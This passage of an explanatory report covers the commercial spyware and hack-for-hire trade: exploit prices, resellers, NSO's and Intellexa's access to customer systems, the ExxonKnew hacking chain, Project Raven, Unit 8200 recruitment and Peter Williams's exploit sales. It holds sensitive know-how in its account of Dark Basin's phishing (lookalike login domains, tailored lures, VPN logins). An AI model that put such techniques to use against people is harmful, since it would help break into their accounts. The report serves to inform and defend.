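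Even the higher offers could make sense for a vendor with many customers. Šturmová puts NSO's revenue from its WhatsApp tool at $31 million or more in 2019. CTech's *Inside NSO’s WhatsApp hack* puts the profit from a single WhatsApp flaw at $40 million. A customer with a $7 million budget could not have bought such exploits alone at Operation Zero's price. But customers who share an exploit all lose it at the same time, as they did in May 2019.

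More vendors now have this capability. Shohat testified in August 2024 that he knew of no competitor in 2018 and 2019 that could attack a wide range of Android phones without the target tapping anything, but he believed some could by the time he testified. Such attacks are also getting harder to build. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) predicts that vendors will rely more on advertisements and other silent ways to open a malicious web page, partly because true zero-click attacks are becoming more expensive.

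AI could raise or lower prices. Charrier and colleagues at Google predicted in March 2026 that attackers would use AI to find flaws and write exploits faster, while software makers would use it to find and fix flaws before anyone exploited them. Faster discovery by attackers should make exploits cheaper and more plentiful, but faster fixing should shorten their working lives, so a vendor would have to find or buy more each year to provide the same service. The Google analysts didn't estimate which effect would be larger or put a figure on prices. Long exploit chains are probably the most exposed to faster fixing, since patching any one flaw can break the chain.

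Resellers work between the vendor and the government. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation*, calls them "indispensable enablers" of the trade. Bangladesh bans direct trade with Israel, yet in 2018 it bought Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021 it bought from Intellexa through a chain of two companies, according to the Atlantic Council. Recorded Future's *Intellexa’s Global Corporate Web* found signs in trade databases that another company had delivered Intellexa's products to customers, directly or through middlemen.

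### How large is the trade?

The first edition of the Atlantic Council's map, from September 2024, contains 435 entities in 42 countries. The second, from a year later, contains 561 in 46 countries. Atlantic Council researchers presented the first edition as a way to look beyond the few famous vendors. To include a vendor, they needed public evidence that it sold spyware, such as its own advertising, press investigations or leaked documents. They then looked for its investors, suppliers, partners and key staff, often in company registers.

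Only 43 of the 130 entries that the Atlantic Council added were new in 2024. Its first search had missed the others, so the industry did not necessarily grow by 29 percent in a year. Four of the 130 are vendors and 55 are individuals. The count probably leaves out some entities, because registers in Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates reveal little or nothing. It probably also includes some defunct companies, because the researchers treated a company as active in 2024 unless they found evidence that it had closed. The clearest change is in the number of American investors, which rose from 11 to 31 and made the United States the largest source of investors in the sample.

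Google's yearly count of zero-days is a rough measure of how much customers use the vendors' products. The count was 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Charrier and colleagues attributed nine of the 2025 zero-days to criminals, fewer than to either spyware vendors or state espionage groups.

These figures cover only attacks that somebody caught and disclosed. The count of zero-days in phone operating systems fell from 17 to 9 in 2024, then rose to 15 in 2025, partly because researchers recovered more complete chains that year and each flaw in a chain counts separately. A single vendor can also have a large effect on the count. CyberInsider reports that Google has linked at least 15 zero-days to Intellexa since 2021.

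### What the vendor can see and switch off

A Pegasus customer keeps the stolen data on its own premises. Eshkar said NSO's staff inspect the customer's server room, check its cooling and power supply, install the machines and connect them to NSO's support centre. NSO runs most of the internet-facing equipment. Its White Services department sets up anonymous accounts and servers, many apparently paid for in cryptocurrency, and the data from infected phones passes through this network to the customer.

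The network is meant to hide who is spying, but NSO normally creates separate accounts and domain names for each customer. So when Amnesty International finds the same account on two victims' phones, it can infer that the same customer attacked both.

NSO has long said that it can't see what its customers collect. According to its product description, support staff can see security alerts but no data about targets or operations, and a spokesperson told The Record that clients alone operate the system. WhatsApp's lawyers argued that NSO "controlled all the server infrastructure" that installed Pegasus and carried the stolen data. Both accounts could be true if NSO can't read the data in transit. Amnesty International infers that NSO must receive at least some information about failed or exposed attacks, because NSO's support centre monitors for them.

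The evidence about Intellexa is more damaging. In a leaked training video from mid-2023, an instructor connects to a customer's Predator system through TeamViewer, an ordinary remote-access program. TeamViewer's control panel lists at least ten customers by code name. A colleague asks whether this is a test system, and the instructor says it is a live "customer environment". The staff then look through its logs for half an hour. The logs include a failed attack on someone in Kazakhstan and show the target's internet address and the phone's software versions. Amnesty International saw no sign that the customer had approved the connection.

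The video is good evidence that Intellexa's staff could watch attacks as they happened, but weaker evidence that they read stolen messages. Amnesty International believes the staff may have been able to reach the dashboard where customers view those messages. If they could, a government that used Predator was exposing its investigations to a foreign company, and possibly to anyone who hacked it.

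A vendor can also cut a customer off. NSO disconnected ten government customers after reports of abuse, according to Šturmová. It could do this remotely, because customers depend on it for new exploits and for the servers that deliver them. A disconnected customer would presumably keep the files already on its machines. It is unclear how often a company will give up a customer worth millions of dollars a year, especially when it needs the money.

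Francisco Partners, an American private equity firm, owned NSO until February 2019. After the US blacklisted it in 2021, NSO defaulted on $500 million of debt, and in 2023 creditors including Credit Suisse foreclosed on its parent company, according to The Record. In October 2025 NSO confirmed that a group of American investors had bought control of the company for tens of millions of dollars. It said that its headquarters would stay in Israel and that Israeli authorities would continue to regulate it.

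## How do hack-for-hire firms work for companies, litigants and the rich?

A company in a lawsuit can't officially buy Pegasus and would rarely need it, because much of what it wants to know is in the other side's email. Hack-for-hire firms sell access to email one account at a time. In Reuters' *How mercenary hackers sway litigation battles* (2022), a former executive of the Indian firm BellTroX said it charged a few thousand dollars for most accounts and up to $20,000 for "priority" targets. Even the higher price is under a third of one percent of what NSO charged for its basic system, though it covers one inbox rather than a year of phone hacking.

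The work can also be quick. In 2012 a German private investigator wanted to find out who was blackmailing a wealthy client. He paid about $3,000 to Appin, an older Indian firm, and had the target's emails within three days.

### One commission from end to end

Clients rarely deal with the hackers directly. For example, ViSalus, which sold diet shakes, was suing sellers who had left for a competitor, Ocean Avenue. ViSalus's director of security, Carlo Pacileo, hired a private investigator, Nathan Moser, for $10,000 a month, and Moser hired a young Indian hacker, Sumit Gupta. From about February 2013, Gupta broke into the email accounts of Ocean Avenue's executives and sent back screenshots and passwords. Ocean Avenue found out and sued, and ViSalus settled. Pacileo and Moser later pleaded guilty to computer crimes. American prosecutors also charged Gupta, who by then had founded BellTroX,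 but never caught him.

US prosecutors describe a longer chain in a case now before a federal court in New York. The case concerns #ExxonKnew, a campaign to hold the oil company ExxonMobil accountable for hiding what it knew about climate change. In January 2016, campaigners and lawyers met privately in Manhattan to plan the campaign. About a month later one of them, Kert Davies, received an email that seemed to be from Facebook, with the message "you have 5 poke". He clicked links in several such emails before he became suspicious, according to *They wanted to hold Exxon accountable. Then they got hacked* (Beaumont, 2026). In April, the Wall Street Journal quoted a private email inviting people to the January meeting, and another outlet published a picture of the email. Citizen Lab's *Dark Basin* (2020) found that one group of hackers had targeted all but two of that email's recipients.

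Prosecutors say a Washington lobbying firm acting for a large oil company gave a list of targets to Amit Forlit, an Israeli private investigator. E&E News' *Court papers link Exxon to climate hacking ring for first time* reports that Forlit allegedly passed the list to Aviram Azari, another Israeli investigator and a former police officer, who hired the hackers. Prosecutors allege that the firm paid Forlit $16 million between 2013 and 2018. Exxon's lawyers later used news articles based on the stolen emails to resist investigations by state attorneys general.

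The table shows this alleged chain. The last column lists the excuse that anyone in each position could give, not what these people and companies have argued.

| Link | In the climate case | What it passes down | What it could say later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Allegedly ExxonMobil, which denies involvement | Money and a goal | It paid for lobbying or legal work |
| Lobbying or law firm | Allegedly DCI Group, which denies involvement | The names of people to look into | It hired an investigator and assumed he would obey the law |
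| First investigator | Amit Forlit, who has pleaded not guilty | The list of names | He gave the job to another investigator |
| Second investigator | Aviram Azari, who pleaded guilty | Email addresses and background on the targets | Very little, if his dealings with the hackers come to light |
| Hacking firm | BellTroX, according to Citizen Lab's technical evidence | Phishing emails to the targets | It never knew the client and only gave technical help |

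Each hand-off leaves less evidence of what the people higher up the chain wanted. A lobbying firm can sign a contract for "research" and never ask how the investigator does it. The hackers may not know who will read the emails they steal, so arresting them might not lead the police to the client. Gupta told Reuters in 2020 that he had only given private detectives "a little technical support", though he added that "downloading mailboxes can be a part of it".

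Journalists can also unintentionally help hide the origin of stolen documents, because a lawyer who cites a newspaper article doesn't have to explain how the newspaper got them. Greenpeace's *Inside the Hack-for-Hire Scandal* repeats a Reuters source's allegation that DCI leaked some of the stolen material to the press to portray Exxon as the victim of a political vendetta.

Stolen material can also be sent straight to the people deciding a case. In 2017, three arbitrators hearing a $1.5 billion dispute over Nigerian oil fields were emailed documents that seemed to ruin the Nigerian government's case. The email appeared to come from the government's own lawyer. He said that hackers had stolen the documents and sent them in his name, and Reuters found that BellTroX had repeatedly tried to break into his account. The tribunal accepted the documents but warned that it might give them little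 weight. It ruled against the side that the leak had favoured. That side's leading member said he had nothing to do with the hacking.

Law firms sometimes play the same role as the lobbying firm in the climate case, though the evidence is more contested. In *Azima versus Dechert et al* (2022), a civil complaint, the businessman Farhad Azima accused the law firm Dechert and others of concealing their role in hacking him. He also accused them of submitting stolen documents to a court after having them "laundered through Lebanon". The complaint, which gives only Azima's side, also mentions Forlit.

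The emails to the #ExxonKnew campaigners showed such a good grasp of who knew whom and who deferred to whom that Citizen Lab doubted the hackers had learned it all from public sources. It concluded that somebody had probably told them whom to attack and which messages might work on each person. The level of detail suggests that this source followed the dispute closely, but it doesn't identify them.

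### How the hackers get a password

Phishing means tricking someone into giving away a password or opening something harmful. Most phishing emails go to huge numbers of people in the hope that a few will respond. Hack-for-hire firms target chosen individuals and tailor at least some of the messages to them.

The best evidence of how these firms work comes from Citizen Lab's research on a hacking group it calls Dark Basin and linked to BellTroX with high confidence. Dark Basin's operators posed as colleagues and lawyers of the campaigners they targeted, offered them confidential documents about Exxon, and sent them fake Google News alerts about the company. They wrote to both personal and work accounts, and to campaigners' relatives, including at least one target's child.

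A link in the email led to a copy of a login page, such as Gmail's or one that the target's organisation used. The page's address began with words like "account" and "gmail.com" but ended in a domain that the hackers owned. A hurried reader tends to look at the beginning of a domain name, but the end determines which site the browser opens. Anyone who typed in a password sent it to the hackers. At least some of the links were set up to forward the victim to the real site afterwards, so the login would have seemed to work.

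The hackers then logged in through an ordinary commercial VPN, a service that hides where a connection comes from. In at least one case, they took a genuine internal email from an account they had broken into and used it as bait for other people.

None of this needs a zero-day, because the victim hands over a working password and the email company sees what may look like a normal login. The sender also loses almost nothing when a phishing email fails, whereas a spyware vendor whose attack fails may expose an exploit worth millions of dollars. Dark Basin sent some of its most valued targets more than a hundred different phishing messages. It attacked some critics of Wirecard, a German payments company that later collapsed, almost daily for months. The hackers may need only one person in an organisation to fall for one of these emails.

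Labour is also cheap. Former employees said BellTroX's office resembled a low-rent call centre, where some staff earned about $370 a month. This kind of persistence therefore takes much less skill than building an exploit chain, and firms can scale it up by hiring more people.

A stolen password gives hackers access to whatever is in the account, but not to the device's microphone or to messages in an encrypted app. They can also lose that access when the victim changes the password. Still, one copy of the mailbox may be enough for a litigant who wants the other side's legal advice.

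### How many people they have attacked

Researchers could count many of the firms' targets because the firms were careless. In 2017 a journalist asked Citizen Lab to look into some phishing emails. The links in them went through a URL shortener, a service that replaces a long web address with a short one. This shortener numbered its links in order, so Citizen Lab could request each number in turn and see where it led. It eventually tracked 28 such shorteners for sixteen months and collected 27,591 web addresses of fake login pages. Many of these addresses contained the intended victim's email address.

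BellTroX's employees made it easier to tie Dark Basin to the company by testing the link shorteners with their own documents, including a CV. Some had posted online about their techniques, with screenshots showing Dark Basin's web addresses. The emails' timestamps also fitted Indian working hours.

Citizen Lab at first suspected a government, but decided from the list of targets that a business was behind the hacking. The targets included hedge funds, prosecutors, oil executives, journalists and people going through a divorce. Often the hackers had attacked only one side of a lawsuit, campaign or business deal.

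Reuters obtained records of more than 80,000 emails that hackers sent to 13,000 targets between 2013 and 2020. The records came from two email providers the hackers had used, and six groups of experts checked them. Analysts at Google, LinkedIn and the security company Mandiant tied the activity to three Indian firms, BellTroX, Appin and CyberRoot. Reuters then matched the targets to 35 legal cases in which hackers had tried to obtain one side's documents. The hackers also targeted about 1,000 lawyers at 108 law firms. At one of those firms, in Paris, they targeted more than 80 inboxes.

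These are mostly counts of attempts, and Reuters often couldn't tell whether the hackers got in. The records also don't show who hired them. Reuters did find at least 11 groups of victims whose emails had leaked publicly or appeared as evidence at trial, and court records show that stolen documents shaped the verdict in several cases. The real number of successes is probably higher, because a client who secretly reads the other side's plans has no reason to publish them.

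Appin seems to have started India's hack-for-hire industry. It made its name in cybersecurity training, and by 2010 one of its divisions was hacking for governments and companies, according to former employees and other people who spoke to Reuters. Reuters' *How An Indian Startup Hacked The World* (2023) describes how Appin broke into the inbox of a man who was promoting a casino for the Shinnecock, a Native American tribe. His emails caused a scandal in the tribe, and its hopes for the casino faded. In 2022, a lawyer for Appin's co-founder, Rajat Khare, denied that Khare had done anything wrong.

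People connected to the firm have fought such reporting in court. Executives linked to one of the hack-for-hire groups won an Indian court order that took a Reuters investigation and the Internet Archive's copy of it offline worldwide, at least for a time. In a September letter published by Sen. Ron Wyden's office (2026), two senators and a congressman told the US Commerce Department that the hackers were also suing Google, Meta, Microsoft and The New Yorker. The lawmakers asked the department to put Appin's successor companies, BellTroX and CyberRoot on the Entity List alongside NSO. Listing would cut them off from American software and cloud services.

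The letter also cites evidence that some of the groups worked for the government of Qatar against opponents of its World Cup bid. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers call on Treasury to sanction hackers-for-hire* (the headline names the wrong department) adds that one alleged target was the wife of Mike Rogers, a former chairman of the House intelligence committee. So the same firms may serve both private clients and states, and a victim can't tell from the phishing email which kind of client is behind it.

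Google's 2022 report on hack-for-hire covered groups in Russia and the United Arab Emirates as well as India. The security company Trend Micro calls the Russian group Void Balaur and has counted more than 3,500 targets. Void Balaur advertised openly on Russian-language forums, and Google found a website with a price list for breaking into email and social media accounts. A customer could order a break-in directly, without a lawyer or investigator to provide distance from the hackers. The Indian firms, by contrast, often work through third parties, according to Google's analysts in a passage that OODA Loop reproduces.

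### The cases against Azari and Forlit

Azari is the most prominent middleman to go to prison. The FBI arrested him in New York in 2019, and he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit computer hacking, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. In November 2023 a judge sentenced him to nearly seven years. Besides the climate campaigners, his targets included government officials in Africa, members of a Mexican political party and critics of Wirecard (Michigan Public, 2025). Azari's lawyer told Reuters that the prosecution related to work for Wirecard. Prosecutors said he had also served numerous American clients, whom they did not name.

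British police arrested Forlit at Heathrow Airport in April 2024 at the request of the United States, which accuses him of wire fraud and of conspiring with others to hack computers and commit wire fraud. He could get up to 45 years in prison. *Alleged Exxon Hacker-for-Hire Loses Extradition Fight In London Court* (John, 2025) reports 128 alleged targets. A London judge approved his extradition in April 2025, and the High Court refused him permission to appeal in March 2026. He reached New York in early April and pleaded not guilty. In mid-October he was still awaiting trial there, wearing an ankle monitor, according to SEJ's *The Israeli Private Eye at the Heart of a Climate Hacking Scandal* (2026).

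The indictment uses code names for the companies, but Forlit's own lawyers named them in their *Defence Skeleton Argument*, a filing in the extradition case. They wrote only that the hacking "is alleged to have been commissioned by DCI Group", a lobbying firm representing ExxonMobil, though some coverage has treated this as an admission that he hacked for Exxon. The lawyers needed the names to argue that the prosecution was political, because many of the targets had ties to the Democratic Party and Exxon was fighting lawsuits by Democratic state officials.

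The British courts did not accept that argument, and it became harder to sustain when the Trump administration, which also opposes the climate lawsuits, brought Forlit to New York (Clark, 2026, *Accused hacker of climate activists extradited to US for trial*). In a sworn deposition, Forlit denied the central claim, saying he had "never commissioned hacking and never paid for hacking" (DeSmog, 2026, *UK Court Paves Way for Alleged Exxon Hacker-for-Hire’s Extradition to U.S*).

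### Why clients rarely face charges

In both American cases, prosecutors have not publicly charged the companies that allegedly benefited. ViSalus settled a civil suit, and the most senior employee convicted was its director of security. In the climate case, prosecutors have publicly charged two investigators but neither Exxon nor DCI.

Prosecutors may charge more people in the Amit Forlit case. At a hearing in April 2026, a prosecutor referred to "individuals above Mr. Forlit", according to Inner City Press' *Hacker Amit Forlit Linked to Exxon Has Motions Due July 13*. When the judge asked whether the government would add defendants, the prosecutor declined to comment.

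The main obstacle to convicting a client is probably that prosecutors would normally have to prove it knew about the hacking or agreed to it. Paying an investigator is legal, and so is using a newspaper article. The investigators are best placed to testify about what the client knew, but they have reasons to stay silent. Naming a client could mean confessing to a crime, and it could also lose them referrals. Goyal, the former BellTroX executive, told Reuters that "genuine work comes only from recommendations". The hackers are usually in a country that has not handed them over. Gupta has been a fugitive from American justice since his indictment in 2015.

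Delay also helps clients, because American prosecutors generally have five years to charge a federal crime. That would make it difficult to start a new case now over emails stolen in 2016, though prosecutors could have filed secret charges before the deadline. A grand jury indicted Forlit in 2022, but SEJ's *Suspect in Hacking of Climate Activists Is Extradited to New York* reports that the court unsealed the indictment only when he arrived in April 2026.

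Victims can sue instead, since a civil claim needs less proof than a criminal conviction. Aviram Halevi, an Israeli investigator, admitted in an affidavit that he had hired Appin to hack a Korean businessman during a dispute over the right to sell Kia cars in Israel. A Tel Aviv court ordered Halevi, rather than his client, to pay compensation and destroy the data.

The arrests don't seem to have stopped the trade. More than two years after Azari's arrest, Facebook's security researchers reported that hackers linked to BellTroX were still trying to get into lawyers' private files.

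### Which past targets resemble an AI company?

None of these investigations was about AI companies, so any comparison with them is inferred from the past targets. The closest match is probably companies in large lawsuits. AI companies are in court over copyright, contracts and what their products do, and in such cases the other side's legal advice can be worth far more than $20,000. In the Reuters data, hackers targeted outside lawyers as well as litigants, so a lab's law firm may be as attractive a target as the lab.

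Investment deals give people another motive to hire hackers. Someone hired Indian hackers to attack Adam Neumann, the co-founder of the office company WeWork, and other executives from August 2017, as WeWork was preparing to announce a $4.4 billion investment from SoftBank. Reuters couldn't find out who hired them, SoftBank's executives denied any knowledge of the hacking, and WeWork said it had blocked the attempts. AI companies raise sums at least as large, and many people would profit from knowing the terms early. Rivals also have a motive, as Ocean Avenue's experience with ViSalus shows, although a large technology company would risk much more than ViSalus, a diet-shake distributor, if its role became public.

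The targets who were public critics, such as the #ExxonKnew campaigners, the sceptics of Wirecard and the American groups that campaigned for net neutrality, were all challenging powerful companies or policies. In a dispute about AI, the people in that position would often be the researchers, campaigners and journalists who criticise the labs, rather than the labs themselves. These critics usually have less money for security than the labs do.

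A stolen mailbox could well contain a lab's legal strategy, its fundraising plans or a colleague's explanation of why a new training method works. It would not normally contain model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, because the files are far too big to email. The lab's security team can protect the work account, but Dark Basin also wrote to personal accounts and to relatives, and an employer has little control over those.

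## How do former intelligence officers carry state skills into private firms?

Breaking into a modern phone is much harder to learn than sending phishing emails, and few places teach it as well as an intelligence agency. Spyware vendors therefore recruit former agency staff, who bring years of experience that a government paid for.

### What moves with a person

The law treats the things that a former officer can bring to a new employer very differently.

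| What moves | Example | What US law restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Skill in finding flaws and writing exploits | Israeli army veterans at NSO Group | Using the skill for a foreign client without a licence |
| Knowing how to run an operation unnoticed | Americans who set up anonymous servers for the United Arab Emirates | Using the knowledge for a foreign client without a licence |
| Contacts | Managers who recruited their old colleagues | Very little |
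| The tools themselves | Exploit code that Peter Williams sold to a Russian broker | Taking them at all, and exporting them |

American arms export rules cover services as well as goods. Helping or training foreigners to design, use or repair a controlled item counts as a "defense service". An American can therefore break the rules by doing their previous job for a foreign employer, even if they take no files with them.

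### Project Raven

From about 2009, the American company CyberPoint helped the government of the United Arab Emirates with hacking, under licences from the US State Department. Many members of its hacking team, known as Raven, had worked in US intelligence. In late 2015 the Emirati government began moving the work to a local competitor, DarkMatter, which lacked the expertise. According to the State Department's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2023), DarkMatter solved this partly by offering Raven's American managers more money. Those who accepted kept working for the same government, in the same building and at the same terminals.

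CyberPoint warned the managers in writing and in person that they would need their own licence. Three of them, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, later admitted in the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* that they never got one. They also recruited more CyberPoint staff by promising better pay and a bigger hacking budget. For about two months the old and new teams worked side by side, and DarkMatter's managers kept using CyberPoint's restricted information.

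The group's best-known tool was Karma, which broke into phones without the victim clicking anything. The court papers don't name the phone maker, but Reuters reported that the phones were iPhones. In May 2016 Baier bought the main exploit from an American company for about $750,000. The exploit was seriously limited as a spying tool because it made a notification appear on the victim's phone, opened the phone without copying anything from it, and might have let the victim or the phone maker trace the attack to its sender.

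The team turned this exploit into a system a government could use in secret. They modified it, combined it with other malware, and set up anonymous servers to hide where the attacks came from and where the stolen data went. Karma automatically collected passwords and login tokens from each phone, and the operators used these to get into the victim's online accounts.

Karma became less effective around September 2016, when the phone maker updated its software. The next month, Baier paid a second American company more than $1.3 million for a better exploit, other tools and maintenance. The new version, Karma 2, succeeded in 90 to 95 percent of attempts until another update around August 2017 made it much less effective.

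The two purchases cost a little over $2 million, less than a third of the basic price of Pegasus a few years later. That figure excludes the team's salaries, so building a system may not have been cheaper than buying one. The purchases show that DarkMatter could buy exploits on the open market but needed experienced people to make them useful.

The team used Karma and Karma 2 in thousands of operations. The Record's *US fines former NSA employees who provided hacker-for-hire services to UAE* lists dissidents, reporters and opposition leaders among the targets. *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI*, a Reuters story published by Fox Business, reports that some victims were allegedly American citizens. The allegation came from Lori Stroud, a former analyst at the US National Security Agency (NSA) who worked on Raven and then became a whistleblower. The team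 also used other methods to hack relatives, employees and associates of its main targets.

Former operatives told Reuters they had thought the work was legal because their superiors said the US government had approved it. Junior staff may have believed this, but it is a poor defence for the three managers, given CyberPoint's warnings. The State Department said it would have refused a licence for some of what Baier did.

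In September 2021 the three men settled with the Justice Department. Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men kept to the terms. According to the agreement, each man had gained at least that much from the work after US income tax. The men also accepted a lifetime ban on US security clearances, and for three years they needed the department's approval for any job connected with hacking.

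News reports often describe all three as former NSA employees, but the agreement states that Gericke never worked in US intelligence. He had served in the US military and then learned, or at least practised, the work at CyberPoint. So a private contractor can pass on state skills to people who never worked for an intelligence agency.

### From Unit 8200 to the spyware vendors

In Israel the route is more direct, because military service is compulsory. The Intercept's *How Israel Became a Hub for Surveillance Technology* (2016) describes how the army steers its brightest conscripts towards Unit 8200, its counterpart to the NSA, and teaches them to spy, hack and build offensive tools. They are still young when they finish their service, and there are vendors nearby.

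NSO's co-founder Shalev Hulio entered the cybersecurity industry long after his military service, according to +972 Magazine's *‘We violated people’s privacy for a living’*, but NSO recruited heavily from Unit 8200 and similar units. In 2014 it advertised on a page for the unit's veterans, promising that recruits would spend 60 percent of their time abroad in "exotic locations". Some recruits reportedly earned more than $30,000 a month. Part of their job was to train NSO's customers in person, which passed on skills learned in the Israeli army to foreign police forces and intelligence services.

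The other vendors recruited similarly. Calcalist's *Citizen Lab’s report points to Israeli cyber’s lack of morals* reports that Candiru, which Yaakov Weizmann and Eran Shorer founded in 2014, hired mostly from Unit 8200. Candiru grew from 12 employees in 2015 to 70 in 2018, according to court filings cited by Recorded Future (2025). That growth was presumably easier because the army unit trains new candidates every year.

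According to Citizen Lab, Paragon's founders in 2019 included Ehud Schneorson, a former commander of Unit 8200, and Ehud Barak, a former prime minister. The Jerusalem Post names three more intelligence veterans among the founders. When an American investor agreed to buy Paragon for $900 million, the newspaper reported that about 20 percent of the price would go to the company's 400 employees. That averages $450,000 each, more than an army can pay.

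Some of the people the army loses this way return as reservists. A former military official told The Jerusalem Post that Unit 8200 had relied on reservists who worked in the offensive hacking industry. Schneorson's move to Paragon caused great anger, and the army stopped recruiting reservists from such companies, partly to keep its knowledge from leaking to them. It has since stopped enforcing that rule. The official's account suggests that the army depends too heavily on the vendors' staff to do without them.

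Sometimes an officer can join a private firm and keep working in the same place. One veteran told +972 Magazine that he was offered a job with a private firm that would keep him in his old unit. "The only thing that changes is your salary," he said. His account is anonymous, but it resembles what happened at DarkMatter, where the Americans kept their desks and changed employers.

### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

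Peter Williams took the tools as well as the skills. He worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's equivalent of the NSA, from about 2007 until the mid-2010s, then joined Linchpin Labs, a small exploit developer. The American defence company L3Harris bought Linchpin and another exploit developer, Azimuth Security, and combined them into a unit called Trenchant. Williams eventually became Trenchant's general manager.

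Trenchant finds zero-days and sells exploits for them to intelligence agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Williams stole at least eight exploit components from its secure network and sold them to a Russian broker. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia dates the thefts from April 2022 to August 2025. Williams signed contracts that promised him up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and he received $1.3 million. The promised sum included regular payments for technical support, so the broker was also buying some of his expertise.

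Williams received a modest price of about $160,000 per component, and full payment would have brought this to $500,000. The broker, Operation Zero, had advertised up to $20 million, though for a complete exploit chain rather than a component. Prosecutors said Williams also earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the same period, but his lawyer and family told the court that he was depressed and had money troubles.

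In October 2024, the FBI told Trenchant that some of its tools had reached a foreign broker. Trenchant opened an internal investigation and put Williams in charge. Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay $10 Million* reports that Williams kept stealing code while one of his subordinates lost his job over the leak. Williams was still selling exploits while meeting with FBI agents about the case.

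On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts his employer's loss at $35 million. That figure is uncertain because it matches an estimate Williams gave the FBI for just two of the tools, and the judge later ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million, on top of $1.3 million in earlier restitution.

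The harm to other people is even harder to measure. Prosecutors said the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices. Williams's lawyer replied that the tools were commercial, not classified, that Williams had picked those least likely to cause harm, and that prosecutors had no evidence he knew or intended that the Russian government would get them. The last point is hard to believe, because Operation Zero openly advertised the Russian government as a customer. The US Treasury says the broker resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber tools* (2026). Researchers suspect a link between Trenchant's tools and the Coruna exploit collection.

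On the day of the sentencing, the Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and five associated people and companies. The State Department used a 2023 law against the theft of trade secrets for the first time, as King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) explains. The sanctions freeze the targets' property in the United States and generally forbid Americans to deal with them. One target was a company in the United Arab Emirates that Zelenyuk had set up to do business in Asia and the Middle East, probably in part to get around existing sanctions on Russian bank accounts.

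### What the rules now cover

When the Raven managers joined DarkMatter, US rules on former intelligence staff working for foreign governments were light. A 2014 law only required those who had held certain sensitive posts to report such jobs, for up to two years after leaving, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs*.

Congress replaced this with bans in 2022. The current version, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, bars people who held certain intelligence posts from doing security, intelligence or military work for any foreign government for 30 months after they leave. The ban also covers work for companies that a foreign government directs or largely finances. It is permanent for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria. Anyone who deliberately breaks it can go to prison for up to five years.

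Each agency decides which of its posts the law covers. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) directive *Requirements for Certain Employment Activities by Former Intelligence Community Employees* tells agencies to consider, among other things, whether a post requires a Top Secret clearance. Employees have 30 to 60 days to opt out of a covered post if they don't want the restrictions.

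Exceptions have become easier to get. Under the directive, an applicant for an exception to the 30-month ban had to show that it was necessary to advance US national security. Since December 2024, the agency has only had to find that the exception won't harm national security. The same test now applies to the permanent ban, where the directive had allowed an exception only if refusing it would have a "grave detrimental impact" on US intelligence operations.

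The 30-month ban would probably not have kept the three managers from joining DarkMatter. Adams had been at CyberPoint since 2010, so his 30 months would have run out years earlier, and Gericke had never held an intelligence post. The ban might have stopped Adams from joining CyberPoint, since its client was also a foreign government. The arms export rules fit the case much better, because they apply to the work no matter how long ago a person left government.

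Israel controls spyware exports more tightly than it controls what former intelligence officers do with their skills. Its export law treats Pegasus as a weapon, so NSO needs the state's permission to sell it abroad. After the Pegasus scandal, the Defence Ministry tightened its licensing and shortened the list of countries that could buy such tools. According to The Jerusalem Post, this led senior hacking experts to move to foreign companies in large numbers, for better pay and more certainty about the rules. Global Anticorruption Blog's *How Regulatory Gaps in National Security Create Corruption* argues that Israel does not regulate what Unit 8200's veterans do with their skills. If so, a stricter export policy may push those skills abroad, where Israel has less control over them.

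### The case for letting people move

Governments also benefit from this trade. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, argues that governments can't realistically develop every exploit themselves or share them all between agencies. The NSA wants to keep its exploits secret for years. The FBI may have to explain its methods in court and often needs access to a suspect for only a short time, so the NSA has good reason not to share valuable exploits with it. Many smaller agencies have a legitimate use for hacking tools but too few staff to build them. Private firms that sell only to responsible governments can supply these agencies, but they need people who know how to build the tools.

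Most officers who leave probably do nothing like what Williams or the Raven managers did, though there seems to be no public count. Many use the same skills for defence, since someone who knows how to break into a system also knows what to fix. The founders of Wiz, a cloud security company that Google bought for $32 billion, had links to Unit 8200, according to Noon Post's *How Israel’s Unit 8200 Is Carving a Path into Silicon Valley* (2026). AI labs hire from intelligence agencies too. A broad ban on moving to private firms would deprive defenders of a lot of talent and might discourage people from joining an agency.

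Trenchant was the kind of firm Uren wants to keep, which weakens his argument. It sold to allied governments and belonged to a defence contractor that presumably already had strict security. Uren accepts that leaks are a risk and expects governments to demand better checks on staff. But background checks alone might not have caught Williams, who had years of government service and whose employer trusted him to investigate his own thefts. King & Spalding also recommends limiting who can access sensitive code and monitoring for suspicious activity. These measures would be more useful against someone like him, provided someone else reviewed the alerts.

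## What do contractors that hack for governments add to a state's reach?

Trenchant's customers buy exploits and do the hacking themselves, but Chinese police forces and intelligence agencies pay private companies to break into accounts and networks for them. Outsiders knew few details about this until February 2024, when somebody posted more than 500 internal files from one such company, i-Soon, on GitHub. In public i-Soon was a respectable cybersecurity firm. The Sichuan provincial government had named it one of the "top 30 information security companies" in 2021, according to Krebs on Security (2024).

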